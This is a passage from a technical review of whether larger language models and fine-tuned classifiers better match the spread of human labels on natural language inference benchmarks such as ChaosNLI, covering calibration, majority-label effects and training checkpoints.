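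The two GPT-3 models have the same number of parameters but differ in their later training, and their distances were 0.048 apart. Under the same method, the distances for the smallest and largest Flan-T5 models were only 0.035 apart (0.293 and 0.258). Ranking all nine models by parameter count would therefore mix the effect of size with other effects at least as large.

Adding solved examples to the prompt did not consistently help the bigger model either. Giving text-davinci-003 five examples reduced its distance on the abductive items from 0.254 to 0.233, but raised it from 0.348 to 0.396 on SNLI and from 0.376 to 0.425 on MNLI. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 barely changed on the abductive items and got slightly worse on SNLI and MNLI.

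Lee and colleagues are right that larger models do not always align better with human disagreement, a conclusion based mostly on comparing GPT-3 with other model families. They are also right that Flan-T5 benefits from scale on ChaosNLI, which they found by comparing Flan-T5 models with each other.

Lee and colleagues' scores are harder to compare with the 2020 ones. They write that none of their language models had a lower distance than RoBERTa-large on the abductive or SNLI items. But they report 0.159 for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on the abductive items, well below the 0.213 that Nie and colleagues reported for RoBERTa-large. The claim and the scores are inconsistent unless Lee and colleagues measured a much lower distance for RoBERTa-large themselves. The comparisons among Flan-T5 models don't depend on this.

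### Llama and Mistral base models

Madaan and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained, so differences in later training could not affect the comparison. They used Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral AI. They took each model's label distribution from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters.

Larger models had lower Jensen-Shannon scores than smaller ones. All six models were closer to people than a uniform guess was, but they remained much farther from people than two groups of annotators are from each other. The pattern was the same on the abductive, SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI. The scores were also below those of BERT from 2020.

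The Llama models give the better evidence about the effect of parameter count because, according to Madaan and colleagues, all three were trained on the same number of tokens. The larger models still used more training compute, since each token takes more computation to process in a bigger model.

Size is harder to define for the Mistral models because the two Mixtral models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has eight alternative blocks but uses only two for a given token. Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token, while Mixtral 8x22B has about 141 billion and uses about 39 billion. The models rank in the same order by total parameters as by parameters used per token, but the gaps between them differ.

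Madaan and colleagues show the scores in a figure without printing the values, so readers can see the direction of the effect but not how much closer the 405-billion-parameter model is than the 8-billion one. If the scores are distances, as seems likely, the reference points place them roughly between 0.07 (the human-human reference) and 0.30 (the uniform baseline) on MNLI, and between 0.06 and about 0.23 (BERT's score) on SNLI.

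The paper includes a table of each model's accuracy on the same items, measured as how often the model chose the label that most of the 100 annotators chose.

| Model | Abductive items | SNLI items | MNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 55.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.2% | 58.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86.1% | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.8% | 48.2% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81.6% | 64.3% | 51.5% |
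| Mixtral 8x22B | 83.7% | 67.8% | 67.0% |

Accuracy also rose with size, with two small exceptions. The 405-billion-parameter Llama scored about one percentage point below the 70-billion-parameter one on abductive items, and Mixtral 8x7B scored nearly two points below Mistral 7B on MNLI. Each part has only about 1,500 items, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

On SNLI, the most accurate of these models reached 68%, while the fine-tuned BERT-large had reached 74% in 2020. Yet Madaan and colleagues found all six closer to the human label distributions than BERT was. Since the newer models chose the majority label less often than BERT, they must be closer because they spread their probabilities more as people's labels are spread, whether because they are less confident on contested items in particular or because they are less confident overall.

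The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, tends to make mistakes on items on which annotators disagreed. Its accuracy dropped clearly as the entropy of the human labels rose, while the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was less closely related to entropy. Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the larger model's errors on MNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one. On the item about annexing Cuba, for instance, the model chose neutral, as 31 of the 100 annotators had.

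They also suggest that the 405-billion model may have learned to track the majority more closely. When they replaced the original labels with the majority of the 100 new ones, its accuracy rose on all three parts, including by 5.6 points on MNLI and 2.7 on SNLI. They describe it as the only model with a consistent rise, but in their figures the 8-billion Llama's accuracy also rose on all three parts, by at most 1.5 points.

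Two features of the test leave some doubt about the size effect. Madaan and colleagues' prompts always listed entailment as answer A, neutral as B and contradiction as C. If a smaller model tends to choose one letter whatever the question, its distribution will look less human for a reason unrelated to how it judges the inference. Lee and colleagues shuffled the order of the options to limit this problem. Madaan and colleagues also did little prompt tuning, relying on an earlier report that Llama models are usually robust to changes in wording.

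Larger models may also have memorised more of the test. Madaan and colleagues searched the training text of two models they had built themselves for eight-token sequences from the benchmarks. Many SNLI, MNLI and abductive items shared such a sequence with the training text, but the overlaps did not raise accuracy. They think the matches come from premises, which were taken from public sources. This makes memorised answers less likely, but they did not check the six finished models or their label distributions.

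### The error in the abstract

The abstract of *Lost in Inference* correctly reports that model and human distributions become more similar with scale, but it gets the comparison with people backwards. It describes this similarity as "still much higher than the similarity between two populations of humans", which, read literally, would mean that models match people better than people match each other.

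The body of the paper shows that the divergence is higher, so the similarity is lower. The authors seem to have replaced "divergence" with "similarity" in the first half of the sentence without changing "higher" in the second. The abstract still had this wording when Madaan and colleagues published the paper at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025.

*Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), which tests models on inferences from mathematical text, repeats the mistake. It quotes the sentence in full and reports confirming it. It adds in the same passage that models show less of a distribution of labels than humans do, which fits the corrected version. This is evidence of a remaining gap between models and people, but it doesn't show how that gap changes as models grow.

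### Scores from 2026

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) prints the values that *Lost in Inference* lacks, though for different models and items. It tested 13 models that accept both images and text, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The test used 225 SNLI items originally labelled neutral, each in two forms, one with the caption as the premise and the other with the photograph it described. Five people labelled each form. The researchers took the models' label distributions from answer-letter probabilities, as Madaan and colleagues did, but assigned the letters to labels at random for each item.

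The table lists Jensen-Shannon distances in order of model size.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Caption as premise | Photograph as premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 0.367, 0.309, 0.289 | 0.593, 0.500, 0.508 |
| InternVL3.5 | 2, 4, 8 | 0.322, 0.244, 0.249 | 0.434, 0.443, 0.426 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 4, 8 | 0.301, 0.278 | 0.470, 0.440 |
| Molmo2 | 4, 8 | 0.253, 0.261 | 0.444, 0.446 |
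| Qwen3-VL | 2, 8 | 0.377, 0.248 | 0.481, 0.454 |

With captions, the largest model was closer to people's judgements than the smallest in four of the five families. The improvements ranged from 0.023 for LLaVA-OneVision to 0.129 for Qwen3-VL. Molmo2 got worse by 0.008, and InternVL3.5 stopped improving after 4 billion parameters. With photographs, the same four families improved from smallest to largest, but InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL gained much less than they had with captions.

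Differences between model families were again larger than most differences within them. Among the four models with 4 billion parameters, distances with captions ranged from 0.244 for InternVL3.5 to 0.367 for Gemma 3. Gemma 3's distance fell to 0.289 at 27 billion parameters, but it was still farther from people than the 4-billion InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 models.

These values are on a different scale from the 2020 ones because Riedler and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which make every distance about 1.2 times as large as natural logarithms do. The best score with captions, 0.244, would be about 0.20 on the earlier scale. The items also differ: ChaosNLI's SNLI part contains only items on which the original annotators disagreed, whereas all five people agreed on 105 of these 225 items with captions.

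Five labels per item also give only a rough estimate of the human label distribution. Suppose 80% of people would call an item neutral and 20% would call it entailment. A model that predicted exactly those shares would still have an average total variation distance of 0.13 from a sample of five votes. The best model in the study averaged 0.185 across all items, so sampling noise could account for much of its apparent error. The noise affects every model, so it matters less for comparing model sizes than for judging how closely models match people.

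The choice of items is a bigger problem for the size comparison. Most of the captioned items kept neutral as their majority label, so a model that always answered neutral would probably match the majority on more than 80% of them. Gemma 3 matched the majority label on 72% of items at 4 billion parameters and 83% at 27 billion. Some of this improvement could come from larger models answering neutral more often, which would help less on a balanced set of items. The models' uncertainty also correlated only weakly with people's. With captions, the median rank correlation between a model's entropy and human uncertainty was 0.24 across two measures of human uncertainty, the entropy of the labels and how unsure annotators said they were.

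In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ChaosNLI to test seven open models of 20 to 70 billion parameters that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Two of the models allow a fairly close comparison of sizes, though the study wasn't designed to measure the effect of size. DeepSeek made both by training existing models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion, on the output of its reasoning model, R1.

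The smaller of the two was closer to the human label distributions on all three parts. After reasoning, its Jensen-Shannon divergences were 0.081 on abductive items, 0.115 on SNLI and 0.072 on MNLI, compared with 0.091, 0.123 and 0.077 for the 70-billion-parameter model. It was also closer before reasoning, so the written reasoning didn't create the difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the smallest of the seven, did as well as the 70-billion-parameter model on MNLI and better on the other two parts.

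The figures from Chen and colleagues are almost certainly divergences rather than distances, so the models' scores on MNLI are far closer to that of a uniform guess (about 0.1) than to the human-human reference (about 0.005). These figures also depend on how they turned the models' raw answer scores into probabilities. They mainly used a method other than the usual softmax, but reached the same conclusions about reasoning when they repeated the analysis with softmax.

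Much larger models also fail to match human judgements. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) split each of 105 items from COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, into two inferences. The resulting 210 inferences are likely or unlikely but never certain. A typical question is how likely it is that the crops perished, given a drought in the region. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models each rated it 30 times. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two with published sizes, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion).

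The models agreed with people fairly well when people found an inference very likely or very unlikely. They rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, and they matched people worst on the inferences that people placed there. For each of the 210 inferences, Gemini 3's 30 ratings varied less than the human ratings. A new group of 30 people rated 30 of the inferences, and their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the first group, so noise in the human ratings does not fully explain the gap between the models and people.

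Kamath and colleagues can't isolate the effect of parameters because each of their eight models comes from a different developer. They also took ratings from answers sampled after the models had reasoned, while Madaan and colleagues read probabilities directly from base models. The results from Kamath and colleagues do show that a trillion parameters are not enough to reproduce the spread of human judgements under their conditions.

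## Why the reports on parameter count disagree

Nie and colleagues fine-tuned small classifiers on recorded labels, while Madaan and colleagues prompted much larger base models. There is a theoretical argument that larger base models should match human label distributions better, though each step is open to objection. The argument applies less well to fine-tuned classifiers.

### The argument from the pretraining objective

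The case for scale rests on four premises:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the true distribution of continuations.
2. The training text reflects the judgements of many individual people.
3. Larger models approximate the distribution of that text more closely.
4. The prompt draws out the part of the distribution that corresponds to people's labels.

Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. A model's average next-token loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match how often each token follows the context, and any excess over that minimum is the KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's.

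Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, apply this to base models. They treat human text as a mixture over writers:

p(u | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) p(u | c, z)

Here c is the context, u is what comes next, and z is the writer, including their beliefs and goals. A model that predicts this mixture well has to cover all the plausible writers, so its probabilities should be spread as widely as people's responses.

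That conclusion holds only in the limit of infinite data and complete training. Most long contexts occur once in the training text, so a model has to infer from similar passages how often writers would choose each continuation. Kang and colleagues offer some evidence that base models can do this in conversation. They compared each model's loss on human replies with its loss on its own replies, which would be equal if the two distributions matched. For base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, the two losses were close. However, equal losses don't prove that the distributions match, and chat replies are very different from NLI labels.

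It is more doubtful that the text reflects individual judgements. Kang and colleagues have to assume that the corpus is representative, but people who write online are not a random sample, and they seldom write down what they find obvious. For example, hardly anyone writes that one sentence entails another. Much of the text that does label sentence pairs this way probably comes from NLI datasets and discussions of them, which usually give one label per item.

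There is good evidence that larger models approximate the text better on average. Ziems and colleagues found that loss on human survey answers and choices falls with training compute, with exceptions such as risk aversion. Those exceptions matter because pretraining loss is an average over trillions of tokens, and answers to NLI questions make up almost none of them, so a model can improve a great deal overall without improving on those answers.

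The prompt is a further problem, because a probability can mean two things. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers sometimes read it as the model's confidence that an answer is correct, and sometimes as the share of people who would give that answer. If a model gives three labels one third each, it may be predicting that people are evenly split, or it may be uncertain which label is correct. Baan and colleagues argue that one distribution can't represent both. They would use it for the human shares and estimate the chance of error separately, for example with a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes.

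A multiple-choice prompt that ends in "Answer:" encourages a model to predict an answer key, because in most text with that layout the next token comes from one. An answer key lists one answer even where people disagree, so a model that became better at predicting answer keys would become more certain on items where people remain split.

### What a majority label does to the target

Majority labels are sharper than the people who produced them. If 60% of people would choose a label, the majority of five people chooses it 68% of the time:

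10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

Suppose 60% of people would choose a particular label. A perfect predictor of the published label, which is the panel's majority vote, would give that label a probability of about 0.68 for a panel of five and 0.97 for a panel of 100. As a model gets better at predicting the published label, its output therefore moves towards these numbers and away from the human share of 0.60.

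With panels of five, on an item where people choose between only two labels, the gap between the predictor and the human share peaks at about 0.15, when the share is near 0.76. That is well below the 0.26 that RoBERTa averaged on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. Majority voting among five people could account for some of a classifier's overconfidence there, but not most of it.

Most of the labels used to train these classifiers came from a single person rather than a majority vote. SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs, and Madaan and colleagues note that four further annotators labelled only about 57,000 of them, or about 10%. MNLI was labelled by a similar procedure.

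In principle, a classifier can learn the distribution of human labels from one label per training pair. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) prove this in *Distributed NLI* for the case where a random annotator labels each pair. The classifier's average loss over random annotators is lowest when it predicts the share of annotators who would choose each label.

SNLI doesn't quite meet that condition. Each hypothesis writer was given a label and asked to write a sentence that fits it, so the single label records what the writer intended, which may differ from what readers conclude. A writer asked for an entailed sentence could easily have written "A woman is listening to music" for the woman wearing headphones, which 93 of 100 later annotators called neutral. A model that predicted writers' intentions perfectly would still be wrong about how annotators label such items.

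Limited data is probably the larger problem. A classifier with hundreds of millions of parameters is trained on the same pairs several times, with the same label each time, and can lower its training loss by becoming nearly certain of every recorded answer. The proof assumes enough data to prevent this. Training on individual labels can therefore cause overconfidence, as training on majority labels can, and a larger classifier may fit the recorded answers more closely.

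Few-shot prompts are a different case. Madaan and colleagues drew their solved examples at random from the training or development sets, and each example shows one answer letter. In the SNLI and MNLI development sets, that letter is the majority label of five people. A base model that recognised this would be right to predict 0.68 on the 60/40 item. But a model can't tell from a handful of letters whether they came from one person or a vote, so any sharpening would depend on what it had already learned about such datasets.

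*Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) tested how the labels in a prompt affect a model's answers. The researchers gave six chat models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, prompts with 45 solved examples of recognising emotions or moral values in text. The examples and their order stayed fixed, but the labels came either from one annotator or from the combined votes of all the annotators.

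Chochlakis and colleagues ranked the sets of labels by how well each model reproduced them. The combined labels came at the 22nd percentile on average, below those of most individual annotators. They suggest that voting makes labels inconsistent, since different annotators win the vote on different items. But combining the votes did not explain the whole gap between these models and a smaller fine-tuned classifier. The models also gave only single answers, so the experiment can't show whether majority labels make a model's probabilities sharper, which remains a conjecture for NLI prompts.

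### How much of the gap is overconfidence

Fine-tuned classifiers can put almost all their probability on an answer that only a minority of people chose. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the premise is "What changed?" and the hypothesis is "Nothing changed." People chose neutral 76% of the time and contradiction 20%, but RoBERTa-large assigned 0.992 to contradiction and 0.007 to neutral. The KL divergence on that item is about 3.4, roughly ten times the average for a uniform guess on MNLI.

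Zhou and colleagues then tried several ways to soften such predictions without changing the kind of model. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same classifier repeatedly with random units switched off and averages the results. A deep ensemble averages several classifiers trained from different random starts. Recalibration is temperature scaling with the temperature fitted to the human label distributions of 100 held-out items. Distribution distillation trains a new classifier on the whole training set, with the recalibrated probabilities in place of the recorded labels.

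Each cell gives the Jensen-Shannon distance from people, followed by the KL divergence.

| Method | Abductive items | SNLI items | MNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.321, 0.406 | 0.383, 0.546 | 0.302, 0.356 |
| RoBERTa-large, unchanged | 0.203, 0.814 | 0.216, 0.466 | 0.302, 0.802 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.194, 0.657 | 0.209, 0.421 | 0.293, 0.732 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.188, 0.505 | 0.195, 0.329 | 0.273, 0.581 |
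| Recalibration | 0.166, 0.162 | 0.189, 0.173 | 0.202, 0.187 |
| Distribution distillation | 0.159, 0.165 | 0.181, 0.180 | 0.197, 0.188 |
| Human-human reference | 0.042, 0.037 | 0.061, 0.041 | 0.070, 0.038 |

Recalibration closed 69% to 84% of the gap to the human-human reference in KL divergence, but only 18% to 43% of the gap in Jensen-Shannon distance. Most of the KL gap therefore came from the classifier's general overconfidence, which a single number could correct. More than half of the gap in Jensen-Shannon distance remained, and it must come from errors that differ between items.

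Fitting the temperature to 10 items worked almost as well as fitting it to 100, and fitting it to the test items helped virtually no further. Accuracy didn't change, because the labels kept their order. Most of the ten worst predictions stayed among the ten worst.

Recalibration also made the classifier's predictions more spread out than people's labels, whereas the other methods' predictions were too concentrated. One item asks whether a professor's career benefited from clerking for a judge, and people split 0.33, 0.66 and 0.01 between entailment, neutral and contradiction. The recalibrated classifier gave 0.31, 0.59 and 0.10. The first two numbers are close, but recalibration gave 10% to contradiction, which almost nobody had chosen.

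Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to human distributions. They first built an artificial dataset in which people split 70 to 30 on one group of points. Fitting to majority labels reduced the usual calibration error from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the error against randomly drawn human labels from 6.3% to 9.6%, which illustrates the majority-label objection. The fitted temperature was 0.62, and values below 1 sharpen predictions.

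Even majority labels helped on ChaosNLI, because the classifiers were very overconfident to begin with. The table shows the calibration error of two classifiers fine-tuned on MNLI, measured against randomly drawn human labels.

| Labels used to fit the temperature | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-v3-base |
|---|---|---|
| None (no recalibration) | 27.8% | 36.0% |
| Majority label | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Full human distribution | 3.2% | 3.5% |
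| One random person's label per item | 2.8% | 3.2% |

One person's label per item worked as well as the full distribution, as the proof by Zhou and colleagues would predict. DeBERTa-v3-base, the smaller of the two models, was more overconfident, so confidence doesn't depend on size alone. Tao and colleagues also tried letting the temperature vary by item according to the classifier's own scores, still fitting it to majority labels. This did slightly worse than a single temperature. Their explanation is that a classifier's uncertainty is only weakly related to disagreement among people.

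The studies differ on how much human distributions add beyond majority labels. Tao and colleagues report a loss that includes the entropy of the human labels, which averages about 0.65 on these items. Subtracting it puts RoBERTa-large's KL divergence at roughly 0.73 before recalibration, 0.24 after recalibration with majority labels and 0.21 with full distributions. Majority labels therefore accounted for about 95% of the improvement. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, they accounted for nearly all of it on abductive items, 70% on MNLI and only 34% on SNLI. Their classifier already matched the majority on 79% of the SNLI items, so majority labels provided little training signal to lower its confidence.

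Researchers have since begun to train language models on disagreement. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for matching the distribution of annotators' labels and gives contested items more weight. It reports the clearest benefits on highly ambiguous items. Like recalibration, this shows that a model can match human label distributions more closely without getting bigger, but it doesn't test whether size helps.

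### Whether overconfidence explains the effect of size

Nie and colleagues found that large classifiers usually had a higher KL divergence than their base versions, even where their Jensen-Shannon distance was lower. This would happen if the larger classifiers were more confident in their predictions. To test this, someone would have to recalibrate small and large versions of the same model and compare them again. Zhou and colleagues used only RoBERTa-large, so their results can't test this explanation.

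*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) comes closest. It covers DistilBERT, BERT-base and BERT-large, which range from 66 to 340 million parameters. For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to human distributions. The score is the sum, over labels, of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares, so lower is better.

| Model | SNLI items: single labels, human distributions | MNLI items: single labels, human distributions |
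|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.184, 0.140 | 0.302, 0.169 |
| BERT-base | 0.206, 0.156 | 0.284, 0.165 |
| BERT-large | 0.318, 0.265 | 0.232, 0.158 |

The temperature that best suited human distributions was about 2.2 to 3.5 times the one that best suited single labels. Dogah concludes from the SNLI items that the harm from calibrating on single labels grows with model size, from 0.045 to 0.053. That conclusion is weak because the SNLI results mostly reflect one poorly trained model. Dogah's BERT-large chose the majority label on only 53% of the SNLI items, compared with 75% for DistilBERT and 74% for the BERT-large that Nie and colleagues trained.

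On the MNLI items, the cost fell from 0.134 to 0.074 as model size increased. Dogah treats this as inconclusive because all three models were only 50% to 53% accurate, which the paper calls near chance. But always guessing the most common label would score 46%, and the BERT models that Nie and colleagues trained scored 51% to 57% on the same part of ChaosNLI, so low accuracy is normal for BERT on these items and is no reason to discard the result.

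When Dogah fitted temperatures to human distributions, the larger models were slightly closer to people on MNLI (0.158 for BERT-large, 0.165 for BERT-base and 0.169 for DistilBERT). Nie and colleagues had found the larger BERT farther away on this part of ChaosNLI. Overconfidence hiding a small benefit of size could explain the reversal. However, Dogah used a different measure and lighter training, and reports no scores for these models before calibration. The results give the overconfidence explanation some support across sizes, but they cover only three small models.

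### Fine-tuning, size range and contested items

Fine-tuning is the most obvious difference between the two main studies, but neither isolates its effect. A direct test would take one family of base models, fine-tune a copy of each size on SNLI and MNLI, and prompt the originals with the same items. If the gap between model and human label distributions shrank with size only for the originals, fine-tuning would explain the disagreement. The recalibration results make this plausible because they show how overconfident models are after fine-tuning. But those results come only from fine-tuned classifiers, so they can't show how prompted models of the same size would compare.

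The studies also cover very different model sizes. The base and large classifiers have about 110 to 355 million parameters, and the prompted models have 7 to 405 billion. A large classifier has roughly three times as many parameters as a base one, whereas the largest Llama 3.1 has about 50 times as many as the smallest, or 3.6 triplings. If distance fell by the same amount with every tripling, Nie and colleagues would have seen just over a quarter of the change across the Llama family. Differences in training could easily hide an effect that small.

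A narrow range of model sizes can explain a weak trend better than a reversed one, and on MNLI all three large classifiers were slightly farther from the human label distributions than their base versions. Even over a wider range, Lee and colleagues found that Flan-T5 improved up to 3 billion parameters and then levelled off at 11 billion. The idea that a benefit appears only above some size is therefore a conjecture, and testing it would require fine-tuned classifiers with billions of parameters.

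Both studies used the same ChaosNLI items, so the selection of contested items can't by itself explain why their results disagree. It could still have hurt the fine-tuned classifiers more. They learned from whole corpora, in which most items are fairly clear, and confidence that suits those corpora is too high for items chosen because annotators disagreed. Tao and colleagues found that the gap between a recalibrated classifier's top probability and the human share for that label grew with the entropy of the human labels, and ranged from 19% to 25% on ChaosNLI.

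The abductive items, which nobody filtered for disagreement, fit this explanation. As models grew, Jensen-Shannon distance improved most on these items and got worse on the filtered MNLI items. But the abductive task also has two labels instead of three, and Nie and colleagues chose the training settings using the same items on which they scored the models. To separate these causes, researchers would need to collect 100 labels per item for a random sample of SNLI and MNLI items, then compare model sizes on that sample.

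### Why a lower average can hide worse modelling of disagreement

Suppose people split 95 to 5 on half the items in a test and 55 to 45 on the other half. One model predicts 50/50 for every item. Another predicts 95/5 for every item and always puts the larger share on the majority label.

| Model | Total variation distance on 95/5 items | Total variation distance on 55/45 items | Average total variation distance | Average Jensen-Shannon distance | Average KL divergence |
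|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50/50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Always 95/5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

The confident model has the lower average on both distances, although its error on the split items is eight times as large. It has learned which label most people choose, but not when people disagree. Ni and colleagues therefore measure distance separately from how uncertainty varies across items.

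KL divergence ranks the two models in the opposite order. If larger models are simply more confident and more often right about the majority label, their average Jensen-Shannon distance can fall while their KL divergence rises. XLNet and RoBERTa both showed this pattern on the abductive items from base to large. The example shows that this explanation is compatible with the published averages, but doesn't prove it.

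*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports a related pattern in content moderation. Larger models were usually less likely to predict a label that none of an item's annotators had chosen, with one dataset as the main exception, but they were more confident when they did. Fewer such predictions would lower the average distance from human label distributions, while greater confidence in them would raise KL divergence.

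A study could settle the matter by measuring the distance between model and human label distributions at each model size, using the same method throughout, and breaking the results down by the entropy of the human labels. It should include both clear and contested items. If larger models are closer to people even on high-entropy items, they are modelling disagreement better. If they improve only on low-entropy items and get worse on the rest, any improvement in the average comes from greater confidence on items where people mostly agree. It would also help to report whether each model's entropy is above or below the human entropy in each group, since a model can be too uncertain or too confident.

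Accuracy can't replace distance in this breakdown. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models' agreement with a held-out human annotator fell from about 0.89 on texts where two people agreed to 0.66 on texts where they disagreed. Even a model that predicted the human label shares perfectly would show such a drop, because when people split almost evenly between two labels, no single answer can match a randomly chosen person much more than half the time.

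Nie and colleagues grouped items by the entropy of their human labels and reported both accuracy and Jensen-Shannon distance. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 in the groups with the most agreement to about 0.5 in those with the least, and distance generally rose. The exception was DistilBERT on the abductive items, whose predictions there were close to uniform.

This breakdown shows that fine-tuned classifiers of both sizes do worst where people disagree. The effect of size remains unclear, because Nie and colleagues compare base and large versions only on whole parts of ChaosNLI, not within the entropy groups. Madaan and colleagues break down accuracy, but not divergence, by entropy. Calculating divergence by entropy group for each model size would need no new labels, only the probabilities that each model gave to each item.

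The closest available evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that larger Flan-T5 and OPT-IML models matched human label distributions better on average but worse on the 100 most disputed items. This pattern is more consistent with larger models being more confident than with their being more sensitive to human disagreement. Both model families were instruction-tuned, so the result may not hold for base models.

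## Whether agreement improves steadily during pretraining

Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a single training run, can test the effect of more training text while the number of parameters stays fixed. Madaan and colleagues followed two runs and report that the gap between model and human label distributions "decreases steadily during training". They don't measure how steady the decrease is, and the smaller model was still at chance accuracy on two of the tasks when its run ended.

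### Measuring steadiness

A perfectly steady improvement is monotonic, which means that every later checkpoint scores better than every earlier one. Real training curves have reversals, and Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, counts them. It looks at every possible pair among n checkpoints:

τ = (pairs where the later checkpoint is better − pairs where it is worse) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A τ of 1 means that every checkpoint is better than all earlier ones, and a τ of 0 means that later checkpoints are worse as often as they are better. If five successive checkpoints have distances from the human label distributions of 0.30, 0.28, 0.29, 0.25 and 0.24, only one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order (0.28 and 0.29), so τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8.

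Kendall's τ ignores the size of each change. A fall from 0.300 to 0.296 gets a perfect 1 if it never reverses. A severe but brief collapse in agreement also barely lowers τ. If each of 20 checkpoints is better than all earlier ones, except for the tenth, which is worse than all the others, τ is still 0.91.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, used τ to see which benchmarks give a stable signal during training. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values, saving each one 21 times over 210 billion tokens. On COPA, which had 100 questions in their test, τ was 0.56 for accuracy but 0.90 for a score based on the models' answer probabilities. Accuracy on a small test jumps when a few answers change, while probabilities can shift gradually. Jensen-Shannon distance also uses probabilities, so it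 could fall steadily even where accuracy is erratic.

### The 8- and 70-billion-parameter runs

The two models in *Lost in Inference* have the Llama 3 architecture and were trained on a mix of web text, code and reasoning data. Each run took 500,000 steps of 4 million tokens each. Madaan and colleagues computed τ for accuracy and for log loss, the negative natural log of the probability the model gave the correct answer.

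| Benchmark | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Log loss, 8B | Log loss, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| MNLI | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Abductive inference | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

If no two checkpoints tie, a τ of 0.77 means the later checkpoint was more accurate in about 88% of pairs. For the smaller model, the share was 67% on MNLI and just over half on SNLI. Madaan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like these may not be suitable for monitoring closely spaced checkpoints at the 8-billion-parameter scale.

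No τ is reported for the divergence from human labels. The only evidence that it falls steadily is a figure that plots the two models' curves without printed values. The log-loss columns are the nearest substitute, since log loss also depends on probabilities, but they cover the whole development sets and use one label per item. Based on those columns, a fairly steady fall in divergence is plausible for the 70-billion-parameter model, but less plausible for the 8-billion-parameter model on SNLI.

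The larger model started to improve on abductive inference after about 250 billion tokens. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance accuracy on MNLI or SNLI in 2 trillion tokens. Meta's finished Llama 3.1 8B, trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, does better, and Madaan and colleagues infer that models of this size learn the task late in pretraining. Late learning would not explain why the smaller model's label distributions moved closer to people's while its accuracy was no better than chance.

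### How agreement can improve at chance accuracy

One possible explanation is that the model was biased toward one answer letter and gradually lost that bias. The prompts always listed the labels in the same order, with entailment as A, so a bias toward a letter was also a bias toward a label.

Suppose people split 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 across three labels on every item, and each label is equally likely to receive each share. Suppose also that a model ignores the items and starts with a strong preference for label A, which fades during training.

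| Stage of training | Probabilities of A, B and C on every item | Accuracy | Average Jensen-Shannon distance | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 33% | 0.45 | 2.03 |
| Middle | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 33% | 0.26 | 1.24 |
| Late | one third each | 33% | 0.21 | 1.10 |

The distance falls by more than half even though the model never uses the premise or the hypothesis. Log loss also improves, while accuracy stays the same (with ties broken at random in the last row). The 8-billion-parameter model's results on SNLI are somewhat similar, with a τ of 0.38 for log loss and 0.05 for accuracy.

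The same results could also occur if a model is learning but its preference for one letter hides this. It might give A a probability of 0.60 when most people choose entailment and 0.50 when they don't. It would then answer A every time and score at chance, even though its probabilities contained some information about the items. The published curves aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

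A comparison with the uniform baseline would help. A model that merely stops favouring one letter will approach that baseline (0.38 on SNLI and 0.30 on MNLI) from above. Going below it is better evidence that the model is using the items, but not proof, because the labels are not equally common. On the MNLI part, one label is the majority label for 46% of items, so a fixed prediction leaning towards it could beat the uniform guess without using the items at all. The best fixed prediction is therefore a stricter baseline.

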